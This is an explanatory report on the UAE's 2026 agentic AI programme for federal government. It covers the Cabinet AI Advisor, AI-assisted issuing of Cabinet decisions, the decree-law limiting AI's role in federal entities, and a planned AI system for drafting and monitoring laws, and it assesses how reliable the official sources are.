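# The UAE's agentic AI government programme and its AI advisers to the Cabinet

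## What did the UAE decide in 2026, and who runs its federal government?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula. Since April 2026 its federal government has had a plan to move half of its work to AI systems that act largely on their own. On 2 September 2026, at the Qasr Al Watan palace in Abu Dhabi, the Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised advisers that analyse what comes before ministers and recommend what to do. It also approved a separate system for issuing Cabinet decisions with the support of AI. The Dubai Media Office, in *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, listed other measures from the same day, including an AI curriculum for every public and private school, rules for licensing self-driving vehicles and a move of federal finance and personnel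 systems to the cloud.

### When the programme began

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Prime Minister, announced the wider programme, the Agentic AI Project, on 23 April 2026. He set the goal of converting 50 per cent of federal sectors, services and operations within two years, or by about April 2028, the Dubai Media Office reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Reports of the Cabinet's September meeting made the project look newer than it was. Sheikh Mohammed told the meeting that "we have launched the largest transformation project for government services", and the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National called the project "newly-launched" in *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), although more than four months had passed since the announcement.

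The government added the Cabinet AI Advisor on 2 September and moved the project to a second phase on 9 September. That day, the ministers who supervise the project discussed the results of the first phase and reviewed the projects that ministries had proposed for the second, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). The Cabinet approved the formal strategy on 25 November, seven months after the Prime Minister had set the target, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). At the same meeting, it approved FedAI, the shared platform for the government's agents, and reviewed the plan for Mira, an AI assistant that the public is to use to access federal services from March 2027.

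The plan for an AI adviser to the Cabinet predates the project. On 20 June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, as The National reported in *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). The plan was for it to also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. The trade newsletter Middle East AI News wrote in *AI advisors for all UAE government* that the rollout to boards followed a successful trial in Cabinet meetings. The official account of the September meeting does not mention the earlier system, so it is unclear how the 32 advisers relate to it. They may be its replacement, a development of it, or the first version to go beyond a trial.

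### What makes AI "agentic"

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, tools and data to carry out a series of steps towards a goal, with little or no human input between steps. Agentic AI is AI that works this way, rather than only answering questions or producing text.

When a driver's licence is about to expire, a chatbot can tell the driver to take an eye test, pay any outstanding fines, fill in the form and pay the fee, but the driver has to do all of it. An agent with access to the right government systems would look up the driver's record, find the eye test result, point out an unpaid fine, collect the money, file the application and issue the new licence. The difference matters most when the system makes a mistake. The driver can check a chatbot's bad advice before acting on it, but an agent may already have refused the licence or issued one to somebody who should not have it.

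Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, made the same distinction in a May speech, which Aletihad published as *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). He compared agentic AI to "an additional team member who executes the tasks you assign". Sheikh Mohammed had gone further in April, describing AI that can run a series of actions "without human intervention".

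Officials and newspapers do not use the words consistently, though. Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026) calls the 32 advisers "AI assistants". Al Gergawi said in May that his ministry alone was running around 140 "Agentic AI assistants", while Middle East AI News's *UAE creates federal government AI* dated the first cohort of four operational agents to the same month. These figures almost certainly do not count the same kind of thing, so a headline number of agents is of little use without an explanation of what each one can do. On the strict definition, an adviser that only makes recommendations falls well short of the agent in the licence example, because a person still has to act on them.

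### The federation and its institutions

Each of the seven emirates (Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah) has a hereditary ruler and its own government. The Agentic AI Project covers only the federal level above them, which consists of the ministries, authorities and other bodies that official texts call federal entities.

The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority. Article 49 of *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, in the official English text on UAE Legislation, requires five of the seven votes for a decision of substance, and the five must include Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so each of those two emirates has a veto. The rulers elect one of themselves President for a five-year term, and the President appoints the Prime Minister with their approval. In practice, the presidency always goes to the ruler of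 Abu Dhabi and the premiership to the ruler of Dubai, according to the Forum of Federations' *Federal Countries*. The President is now Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and the Prime Minister is Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum.

The Cabinet is the federal executive. It drafts federal laws and the budget, issues the regulations that put laws into effect, and supervises the federal civil service. It decides by majority vote, and the Prime Minister breaks ties. Ministers answer for their policies to the President and the Supreme Council. Cabinet meetings are closed, so outsiders will learn how ministers treat the Cabinet AI Advisor's recommendations only if the government chooses to tell them.

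The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development (the Ministerial Council from here on) sits below the Cabinet. It reviews the policies, laws and strategies that federal entities submit and makes recommendations on them to the Cabinet. On 28 April, five days after the project was announced, Sheikh Mohammed changed its name from the Ministerial Development Council and gave it supervision of AI across the federal government, as the Dubai Media Office reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. People were therefore already reviewing proposals for the Cabinet before the 32 AI advisers were introduced, and the new system is meant to work for both bodies.

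The nearest thing to a parliament is the Federal National Council, which the UAE Government's official portal classes as consultative (*The Federal National Council*). The rulers appoint half of its 40 members and choose who belongs to the electoral colleges that elect the other half. The colleges had 6,595 members nationwide in 2006 and 135,308 in 2011. The Federal National Council may approve, amend or reject draft federal laws, which then go to the President and the Supreme Council for ratification. Its members can question ministers. But the Cabinet can block a general debate by declaring it contrary to the highest interests of the federation, and the President can dissolve the chamber with the Supreme Council's consent. The chamber's legislative role covers only draft laws, and the AI programme has so far advanced through Cabinet decisions. The official accounts of those decisions mention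 no vote in the Federal National Council.

The US-based group Freedom House, in *United Arab Emirates* (2026), gives the country 18 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. It notes that political parties are illegal and that all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with the seven rulers.

### The people in charge

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced the project and chairs the Cabinet that approves each step. In April he said the government would judge ministers and directors general over the two years partly on how fast they adopt the technology.

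Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan oversees the project and chairs the Ministerial Council. He is also a Vice President, Deputy Prime Minister and head of the Presidential Court. Al Gergawi leads the project's execution as chairman of a dedicated taskforce, apparently the same body as the executive committee named in later reports.

Omar Al Olama became the world's first minister of state for AI in 2017. Since June 2026 he has also chaired a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet. It takes over the work of his AI office, the UAE Data Office and the telecoms regulator's digital government arm, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. Its duties include setting AI standards and making sure federal entities comply with them.

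Al Gergawi has divided the work into five tracks. Al Olama leads the track on technology and data. Ohood Al Roumi, a minister of state, is responsible for training. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, is responsible for internal operations such as finance and procurement. Huda Al Hashimi and Mohammed bin Tuleiah, two senior officials of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, lead the tracks on strategy and public services. Each minister personally heads a team within the ministry that sets targets and progress indicators, under the rules described in the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Crown Prince of Dubai and a Deputy Prime Minister, also has a public role, as reported in The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026).

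These bodies all either consist of Cabinet members and their officials or report to the Cabinet. The official statements on the project's structure name no supervisor from outside the executive.

### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches the e-Government initiative | Aletihad |
| 2013 | The government switches to "smart government", with services round the clock | Aletihad |
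| 2017 | The UAE appoints the first minister of state for AI and launches an AI strategy | Dubai Media Office |
| 2020 | The government sets up a ministry for AI, the digital economy and remote work | Dubai Media Office |
| 20 June 2025 | Sheikh Mohammed announces an AI system as advisory member of the Cabinet | The National |
| 23 April 2026 | Sheikh Mohammed announces the Agentic AI Project and its 50 per cent target | Dubai Media Office |
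| 28 April 2026 | The Ministerial Council takes its present name | Dubai Media Office |
| 18 May 2026 | The Cabinet assigns roles to ministries and approves the first list of services | Dubai Media Office |
| 20 May 2026 | Al Gergawi presents the five tracks to more than 400 senior officials | Aletihad |
| June 2026 | Fifty federal entities begin 90-day sprints to build their own agents | Middle East AI News |
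| 14 June 2026 | Sheikh Mohammed approves the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority | Dubai Media Office |
| 2 September 2026 | The Cabinet approves the Cabinet AI Advisor | Dubai Media Office |
| 9 September 2026 | The Ministerial Council reviews the second phase | Aletihad |
| 25 November 2026 | The Cabinet approves the agentic AI strategy and FedAI | Gulf News |
| 27 November 2026 | The National reports that 17 partners have joined the federal AI ecosystem | The National |

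### How far to trust the sources

Most public information about the programme comes from the government that runs it. The Dubai Media Office, the press office of the Prime Minister's emirate, publishes full accounts of Cabinet meetings, and the state news agency, WAM, distributes much the same material. Since January 2026, WAM has belonged to the National Media Authority, a body attached to the Cabinet that also licenses and regulates the press, according to State Media Monitor's *UAE* (2026).

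Local newspapers that agree on a detail may all be repeating one source, WAM. The Aletihad reports of 20 May and 9 September and the Gulf News report of 25 November are WAM texts, and The National relied on WAM for its account of the 2 September meeting. The National's ownership is another reason for caution, because State Media Monitor links its owner, International Media Investments, to Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the project. Reporters Without Borders ranks the UAE 158th of 180 countries for press freedom and notes that journalists who criticise the authorities face surveillance and prosecution. The lack of critical local coverage is therefore weak evidence that the programme is going well.

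Official statements are still the best evidence of what the Cabinet approved, when, in what words, and whom it put in charge. They are weaker evidence of what is in daily use, and weaker still of results. For example, the September account of the Cabinet meeting reported 308 million digital transactions and 92 per cent customer satisfaction with priority services, but those figures describe 2025, before the Agentic AI Project existed, so they do not measure what agents have achieved. In May the Cabinet approved a list of services to convert during the first phase. In September, Aletihad carried WAM's summary of that phase, which covered building skills, surveying government services and setting priorities, but gave no figure for services that had moved to agents.

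## What does the Cabinet AI Advisor do, and who makes the decision?

As far as the public record shows, ministers still make the decisions, and the 32 AI advisers help them prepare and follow up afterwards. AI's role is less clear in the second system that the Cabinet approved on 2 September, which is for issuing Cabinet decisions with the support of AI. The official statement describes this system in a single sentence, which could mean anything from AI drafting paperwork to AI taking routine decisions itself.

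The Dubai Media Office published the statement in English. A version in Arabic, which is fuller in places, appears in *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026), a report of the meeting by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. The Arabic wording deserves more weight where the two differ, because Arabic is the UAE's official language.

The Arabic text calls the 32 components "assistants", and its term for agentic AI means "assisting AI", with the English words added in brackets. This is probably why English-language newspapers call the advisers assistants, and why Al Gergawi spoke of "Agentic AI assistants" in May. Readers can't infer from the word how much the software can do on its own.

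### How a proposal moves through the Cabinet

If a ministry wants to amend the rules on self-driving vehicles, which the Cabinet approved at the same meeting, its proposal follows the established route through the Ministerial Council and then to the Cabinet. The Cabinet AI Advisor works for both bodies, but the government has not said when a ministry's file enters the system, or whether the ministry sees the analysis before ministers do.

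The Ministerial Council is the most likely entry point for the AI advisor, because it sees proposals before the Cabinet does. If so, the Council and the Cabinet will rely on the same software. A minister who sees the AI and the Council recommend the same thing may then overestimate how independent the two recommendations are.

The official statement is clearer about the next step, in which the advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject. For the vehicle rules, that might mean the cost of inspections, the effect on taxi companies, the number of drivers who would lose work and the change in emissions. These examples are illustrative, since the statement lists the four kinds of impact but doesn't explain how the advisers assess them. The method matters because an AI model can write a fluent paragraph about costs without calculating anything, or it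 can run an economic model on the ministry's data, and both would count as an assessment of financial impact.

The fullest public comments on this step come from outside the Cabinet. Yasser Al Shehhi, an AI strategy specialist, told the state news agency, WAM, that one of the system's main strengths is linking effects across sectors, since a transport policy can also affect the economy, infrastructure and society. He was one of three members of the UAE National Experts Program, a training scheme, whose views WAM collected for Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026). Nothing in the article indicates that any of them built or used the system, so their comments are better evidence of what its supporters expect than of what it does.

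The advisers then compare the proposal with "global best practice" and with the UAE's national priorities. The Arabic text adds that they look at the results of those practices, which is harder than identifying the practices themselves. For example, finding out whether another country's licensing rules for driverless taxis prevented accidents takes data and judgement. The statement does not explain who decides what counts as best practice, or how the system weighs one national priority against another.

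The system also connects new topics to relevant past Cabinet decisions, according to tbreak (2026), a technology site that took the detail from The National and WAM. This may be one of its most useful functions. The Cabinet passed 16,000 resolutions between 2006 and 2025, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet, reviews national achievements*. No minister can remember them all, so finding an old decision that conflicts with a new proposal would help even if the system's policy advice were mediocre.

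The advisers then draw a recommendation from "an approved set of inputs and sources". This probably means that officials have chosen which documents and data the system may consult. Such a list would lower the risk that a recommendation rests on an unreliable website, but it would also give whoever approves it considerable influence over what ministers learn. If the list held only government reports, a foreign study critical of a UAE policy might never reach the Cabinet through the advisers. The statement does not identify who approves the sources. The list also would not control everything that goes into the advice, because an AI model draws on what it learned in training as well.

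It is also unclear how the 32 advisers arrive at one recommendation. tbreak mentions "final recommendations for each subject", which suggests that some part of the system combines their work. If the finance adviser opposed the vehicle rules and the environment adviser favoured them, ministers would presumably want to know, but neither version of the statement indicates whether they would see the disagreement or only the combined result.

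The official text is least explicit about who makes the decision. It describes the advisers as supporting the Cabinet's work and gives them no vote, so ministers still decide by majority. The experts in WAM's article say more directly that the system will support ministers without replacing the human role in making decisions. The government has not said whether ministers receive the advice as a document before the meeting, as answers to questions during it, or both.

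The last step is follow-up, and the government has said what this is for but not how it will work. Sheikh Mohammed told the meeting that the system would support ministers day and night, tracking their decisions and whether officials were carrying them out. Mohammed Al Ketbi, another expert interviewed by WAM, described how agentic AI in general could do this. It would break a goal into tasks, monitor progress, identify delays and risks, and determine when further action is needed. In the vehicle example, it might detect that the testing procedures were a month late.

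The public description leaves open who would hear about the delay. If only the responsible minister did, the system would work as an aid to ministers. If the Prime Minister's staff did too, it would also be a way to supervise ministers, whom the government already judges partly on how fast they adopt AI.

The Cabinet authorised the system's use as well as its development. The English statement refers to its "launch and rollout", and the Arabic to its launch and the start of its use. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) also reported that ministers had approved its "launch and use". There is much less evidence that the system has actually been used. Two weeks later, the emirate of Abu Dhabi announced that its Executive Council had held a first meeting with an agentic AI platform (*Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council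 meeting*, The National, 2026), but that platform belongs to the emirate and is separate from the federal system. No comparable account appears to exist of a federal Cabinet meeting at which the 32 advisers helped to shape a particular decision.

### The system for issuing Cabinet decisions

The second approval of 2 September may matter more than the 32 advisers, though it has received far less attention. In the English version, the Cabinet approved "a system to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor. The stated aims are continuity of work and speed.

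On the most modest reading, ministers make the decisions and the Advisor is office software that drafts the formal text, checks it against existing decisions, sends it for signature and notifies the ministries concerned. The word "issue" supports this reading, since issuing a decision can mean just putting it into its official form.

A second possibility is that the system lets ministers decide between meetings. The AI would prepare a file on each matter, circulate it with a recommendation and collect ministers' approvals. This fits well with the stated aim of continuity and with Sheikh Mohammed's post on X, in which he wrote that the government "does not stop. Its decisions continue," in Aletihad's translation.

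The Cabinet's workload would give it a reason to want such a system. Its 16,000 resolutions over 20 years average more than 15 a week. On 2 September alone, it approved the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda, along with new policies on schools, vehicles and tourism. Ministers cannot have debated all 70 at length, though many of the 70 may not have needed long debate.

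On the most far-reaching reading, the Cabinet would delegate certain kinds of routine decision to the AI. It would set rules in advance and the AI would issue decisions within them, with people checking some of the decisions or stepping in when something looked wrong. "Governed framework" would then refer to the limits on what the system may decide. Official language elsewhere in the programme gives this reading some support. When the Dubai Media Office announced the renaming of the Ministerial Council in April, it described the aim of the wider project as "more autonomous execution and decision-making".

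The Arabic text narrows the choice only slightly. Its word for the new system, *nizam*, can mean a technical system or a set of regulations, so the Cabinet may have approved a procedure rather than software. In the Arabic sentence, AI supports the governance framework, and the Cabinet issues its decisions "using" the Cabinet AI Advisor. "Using" could mean that a minister reads the AI's advice before signing, or that the Cabinet lets it approve routine agreements. The Arabic does make clear that the continuity in question is that of government business as a whole, which mildly supports the idea that decisions are made between meetings.

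On 8 December 2026 the government announced a federal decree-law on the use of AI by federal entities. Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026) summarises it most fully. Under the decree-law, AI may assist a federal entity but not replace it, and using AI does not amount to delegating the entity's powers. AI may help with analysis and recommendations, but it may not take the place of the responsible body where the law gives that body discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful options. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026), published by Gulf News, describes the same limits in English.

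Much of what a cabinet does is discretionary. For example, no law dictates whether the UAE should have an ecotourism policy or what should be in it. If the decree-law covers the Cabinet, it rules out handing such decisions to AI.

However, it is uncertain whether the law covers the Cabinet. According to Al Bayan's summary, the law applies to federal entities, their committees, and the bodies and people entrusted with government tasks. The summary describes the Cabinet as the authority that will write the detailed controls but does not list it among the users of AI.

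The decree-law also exempts AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions, provided that it cannot independently choose a course of work or carry out procedures through other tools. The 32 advisers would probably qualify when they assess a proposal, even though the government calls them agentic. A system that circulates and issues decisions would be less likely to qualify, because it takes actions as well as making suggestions. The law requires human review in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, but it does not ban automatic decisions in general, and it appears to allow automation wherever no other law expressly forbids it.

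Approval between meetings best fits this evidence. It explains the emphasis on continuity, gives the Cabinet AI Advisor an obvious role, and is consistent with the principle that people keep their discretion. Nothing published so far rules out delegating minor, rule-bound decisions to AI, but delegating important ones would contradict the policy that the government set out for its own ministries three months later. The framework would settle the question, but the Cabinet's statement neither reproduces it nor summarises its rules.

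### The National AI System of 2025

Another AI system, the National AI System, was given a place in the Cabinet before the Cabinet AI Advisor. Sheikh Mohammed announced it in a post on X in June 2025, and it was due to join as an advisory member in January 2026. It was also to advise the body that is now the Ministerial Council, and the boards of federal entities and government companies. The National quoted its purpose, which was to "conduct immediate analyses of their decisions, provide technical advice" and make government policies more efficient. Sheikh Mohammed did not explain in the post what membership meant for software, whether an advisory member would attend every meeting, or whether it could raise a subject without being asked.

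The evidence that the National AI System took its Cabinet seat on time is weak. The Cabinet held its first meeting of 2026 on 5 January, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed praises UAE efforts to 'strive for first place'* (2026). Ministers reviewed 20 years of government achievements, including those in AI, so the meeting was an obvious occasion to introduce the new member. The Dubai Media Office's long account of the meeting mentions the appointment of the first AI minister in 2017 and the creation in 2025 of a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which works on AI for legislation. It does not mention the National AI System, and its attendance list contains only people. Officials may have left the system out because the review ran only to the end of 2025, but the government readily publicises its AI firsts and would have had good reason to mention this one.

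Two sources describe the system as already in place. Abu Dhabi Media Office's topic page *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it in one sentence as "an advisory member on all federal, ministerial, and government company boards". The page is undated, gives no example of the system at work, and closely follows the wording of the 2025 announcement. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, from the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, dates the deployment on federal boards to January 2026 but cites no official source. Both sources refer to boards, and neither confirms that the system advised the Cabinet itself.

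The newsletter is also the source of the claim that the Cabinet had tried the system successfully before the announcement. The passage that The National quoted from Sheikh Mohammed's post does not include it. The claim seems to refer to the Regulatory Intelligence Office's project, which Middle East AI News credited with already speeding up legislation by 70 per cent. But in November 2026 the Cabinet's secretary general, Maryam Al Hammadi, described a legislative AI system that was still in development and was meant to speed up the work by up to 70 per cent, as reported in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The newsletter, which labels its articles as written and edited with the assistance of AI, therefore probably reported a target as if it had already been met by mid-2025.

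The official descriptions of the 32 advisers and the National AI System overlap, since both systems are meant to analyse policy and advise the Cabinet and the same ministerial council. Unlike the National AI System, the advisers approved in September do not extend to the boards of federal entities and government companies. They also start work on a proposal before a decision is made, whereas the 2025 announcement described analysing the councils' decisions. In September Middle East AI News presented the advisers as building on the legislative project of 2025, but the official statement does not make that connection.

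The Cabinet AI Advisor is most likely a late and more detailed version of what Sheikh Mohammed promised for January. He called it "a new step" in September, and the Cabinet approved the start of its use, which would be odd if a similar system had already been advising the same ministers for eight months. A first version may have run unannounced in the meantime. It is even less clear whether the boards have an AI member, because the September statement neither confirms that they do nor withdraws the promise.

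### What the government has not disclosed

The official description covers the Cabinet AI Advisor's purpose in detail but includes little about what it consists of. The table lists the main gaps as of early December 2026.

| Question | Nearest public information |
|---|---|
| Which AI models does it use? | The September statement names none |
| Who built it or supplies it? | The statement names no supplier; tbreak notes that agents from Microsoft and the company Inception42 belong to a different project |
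| What are the 32 specialisms? | Four kinds of impact, but no list of advisers |
| What are the approved sources, and who approves them? | Only the phrase "an approved set of inputs and sources" |
| How did the government test it before launch? | No results in the statement; the newsletter's claim of a successful trial concerns the earlier system |
| Does anyone keep or publish the advice? | A principle that the system protects the confidentiality of Cabinet matters |
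| Must ministers respond to a recommendation? | Nothing in either language |

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Cabinet papers can contain budget plans, security matters and negotiating positions, and publishing the AI's analysis of a draft treaty would help the other side. The statement also commits the system to the UAE's cybersecurity standards, and a detailed account of its design could help an attacker. Neither is a strong reason to withhold a list of the 32 specialisms or a summary of the test results.

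The last two rows of the table matter most to who decides. Sultan Al Raeesi, the AI policy expert quoted third in WAM's article, welcomed the system but said that AI's growing role in policymaking needs clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. The December decree-law partly meets this need by requiring the government to tell a person when AI plays a substantial role in preparing a decision with legal effects for them, subject to secrecy and security requirements. This duty doesn't cover general policies, such as the rules for self-driving vehicles, because they have no particular person to notify.

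If the Cabinet recorded each recommendation and the ministers' reasons for accepting or rejecting it, an investigator could later work out how a decision was made. Suppose the amended vehicle rules led to a series of crashes. The ministers might have ignored a warning from the AI, followed bad advice from it, or never opened the analysis. Without a record, even the Cabinet might struggle to establish which of these had happened.

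## How is AI used to write laws and plan policy?

The UAE is building an AI system to draft and monitor its laws, and since August 2026 it has been planning other AI systems for government strategy. Official accounts of both describe aims rather than results. The Cabinet approved the legislative system in April 2025, a year before Sheikh Mohammed announced the Agentic AI Project, and set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to lead its design and introduction. The office is part of the General Secretariat of the Cabinet, which Maryam Al Hammadi heads.

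The General Secretariat explained its reasons to more than 120 officials that May. The number of regulations had grown considerably, and some were redundant or overlapping, which made them hard to keep up to date, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025).

### What the system is supposed to do

The system starts with a database that links federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. In January 2026 the government published a white paper that calls this a "unified regulatory digital twin", meaning a live digital copy of the country's laws and how they operate. The government wrote the paper with Presight, a company in the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, and the consultancy PwC,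 according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). PwC is not a neutral judge of the system because it is also helping to design it.

If the government wanted to require delivery companies to give motorcycle riders a midday break in summer, the database would need every labour, traffic and licensing rule that affects riders, with the dates each version applied. It would also have to include the rules of financial free zones such as the Dubai International Financial Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. Court rulings are harder to link than laws because the system must connect a judge's reasoning to a particular article of a law. For example, a ruling on whether riders count as employees could determine whether the new rule covers them.

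Next, the system looks for gaps and contradictions. A language model could find two laws that define "working hours" differently, and simpler software could catch a reference to a repealed article. Gaps are harder to assess, because lawmakers may have left a rule out deliberately. The model could detect that no law gives riders a break, but someone would still have to decide whether one should.

The system is also meant to follow foreign legislation in real time and assess its relevance to the UAE. This requires a steady supply of foreign laws, reliable translation, and information about enforcement, since a strict midday break rule may have had no effect in a country without inspectors.

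The AI then proposes a draft for specialists to review. Drafting is the step best suited to a language model, provided officials have told it what the rule should achieve and which exceptions they want.

A language model can list the rule's plausible effects before it is issued, but estimating their size requires figures on riders, orders, pay and accidents, and an economic or statistical model of how companies would respond. If companies made up for lost time by rushing riders in the evening, the break could reduce heatstroke but increase crashes. Past data may not show this if nobody has tried a similar rule.

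The government can also find out through its Legislation Lab, which tests new technologies and business models that existing law obstructs or does not cover. Al Hammadi said in November that self-driving vehicles were already operating commercially after successful tests through the lab, according to Al Bayan. A trial of the midday break in one city would provide data on real behaviour for a simulation.

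Finally, the system measures a rule's effects once it is in force. Sheikh Mohammed said in 2025 that it would track the "daily impact of laws on our people and economy". Hospital records could show within weeks whether fewer riders had heatstroke, but a cool summer would also reduce cases. To separate the two effects, the government would need a comparison, such as an emirate that introduced the break a year later. For a law on schools, even good daily data would be little help in measuring results that take years to appear.

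The General Secretariat's May presentation also included "monitoring and immediately enforcing" laws through direct connections to government databases, a function that most coverage of the plan overlooked. In the example, software could compare delivery times with the break hours and fine the company. Someone would first have to turn the law, including its exceptions, into exact conditions, and any mistake in those conditions would be repeated in every case.

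### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

In a statement of April 2025, the Cabinet promised that the system "will accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent". The figure covers research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, so the common claim that drafting alone becomes 70 per cent faster is a misreading. The statement includes no baseline, sample of laws or method. A month later the General Secretariat spoke of shortening the process "from months to weeks", which was also an expectation.

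In November 2026 the figure was still a target, and the government hoped to open the system in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. None of these statements indicates that anyone has measured a saving.

The 70 per cent figure is also ambiguous. If a law now takes 100 days, cutting the time by 70 per cent would leave 30 days, but making the process 70 per cent faster would leave about 59. "Months to weeks" fits the first reading a little better. On that reading, consultation, review, approval and anything else people still do would have to fit into 30 days, even if the AI did its part instantly. If those steps now take 40 days, AI could save at most 60 per cent of the time without shortening them.

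The UAE was already changing its laws quickly. Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) reports that Al Hammadi told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the country had changed 90 per cent of its laws in four years. She described the new system at the same event as still being developed, so it cannot have contributed much to these changes, and slow drafting does not seem to have been a serious obstacle before AI.

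One of the white paper's principles ranks "legislative coherence and clarity" above "faster law", Pinsent Masons reported. That order is sensible for a government worried about overlapping rules, but of these two goals, public accounts of the system give a numerical target only for speed.

### Who approves the laws, and what lawyers and researchers think

The General Secretariat said in May 2025 that human legislators would be responsible for approving and issuing regulations, and that AI was a supporting tool. The white paper develops this into a framework called Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, under which people still make the decisions at every critical point. At Davos, Al Hammadi said that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

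The government has been consistent on this point, but human approval can mean a careful reading or a quick signature. If AI tripled the number of drafts and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each draft would get a third of the attention. Hashem Al Ahdal, writing for a Dubai law firm, recommended mandatory human review before a draft is submitted for approval. Specialists with time to compare the text with existing law would then do the main check, rather than ministers at the end.

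Outside researchers found the plan unusually ambitious when it appeared, but noted that the UAE had given little detail. Other governments were using AI to summarise bills or improve services, but not to suggest changes to existing laws, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *It's happening, UAE edition* (2025). Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, saw an ambition to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator", PYMNTS reported.

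Vincent Straub, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thought that predicting which laws need amending could save governments money they usually pay law firms for reviews. He also warned that AI could generate false or incoherent information, according to The Jerusalem Post. Legal experts cited in Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws* worried that AI might misinterpret legal texts. AI models have improved greatly since these reactions, and software can automatically check whether a cited article exists. Misreading is harder to catch, because a draft can cite the right article and still misstate what it requires.

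Hesham Elrafei, who drafts laws in the UAE, gave the most enthusiastic response. In remarks to The Telegraph quoted in Legal Cheek's *UAE turns to AI to draft the laws of the future* (2025), he contrasted the plan with parliaments where laws get stuck in political debate, and called the new approach "faster, clearer, and based on solving real problems". The comparison doesn't fit the UAE well, since the Federal National Council is largely consultative and the government changed most of its laws in four years. Debate can also reveal problems that no database contains, as delivery companies and riders probably would if asked about a midday break. Al Hammadi said in November that the system would also draw on the public's opinions, which might help, depending on how officials collect them.

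The main effect on businesses may be more frequent rule changes. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects faster changes in regulation and closer, real-time oversight. A company that has just rewritten its riders' contracts may prefer a slightly outdated rule to one that changes every few months.

### Has AI already written a law?

Sanders and Schneier noted in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025) that a Brazilian municipality had passed the first law known to have been written by AI. They pointed out that this requires no change in procedure, because a single legislator or assistant can use a chatbot to draft a bill. In *AI-Generated Law* (Schneier on Security, 2025), they called the UAE's plan "not really a first and not necessarily terrible".

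In its official accounts of the system, the UAE does not name a law or policy produced with it. Officials may have used a prototype, or ordinary AI tools, without announcing it. Passing an AI-written law would prove little about the law's quality, since a legislature can pass a badly drafted text.

The same accounts contain no test results for the system's drafts, although the UAE could test it on the hundreds of pages of law amended in its recent overhaul. The office could give the system an old law and the policy instructions behind the amendment, then ask experienced drafters to compare its text with the official one without knowing which was which. They would look for undefined terms, broken references, conflicts with other laws, and cases that the rule covers by accident. Unpublished amendments would make the best test cases, because published ones may be in the model's training data.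 Drafters should also record how long they spend correcting the AI's text, since corrections could cancel out the time saved in drafting.

### The strategic workstream

The Agentic AI Project's strategy track, led by Huda Al Hashimi, is responsible for planning policy. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, presented it in May 2026, and more than 100 officials attended the August workshop that began its implementation. According to Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*, the track covers seven areas: strategies and the projects that carry them out, forecasting and intelligence, policymaking, the organisation and governance of federal entities, their performance, their innovation, and the country's competitiveness.

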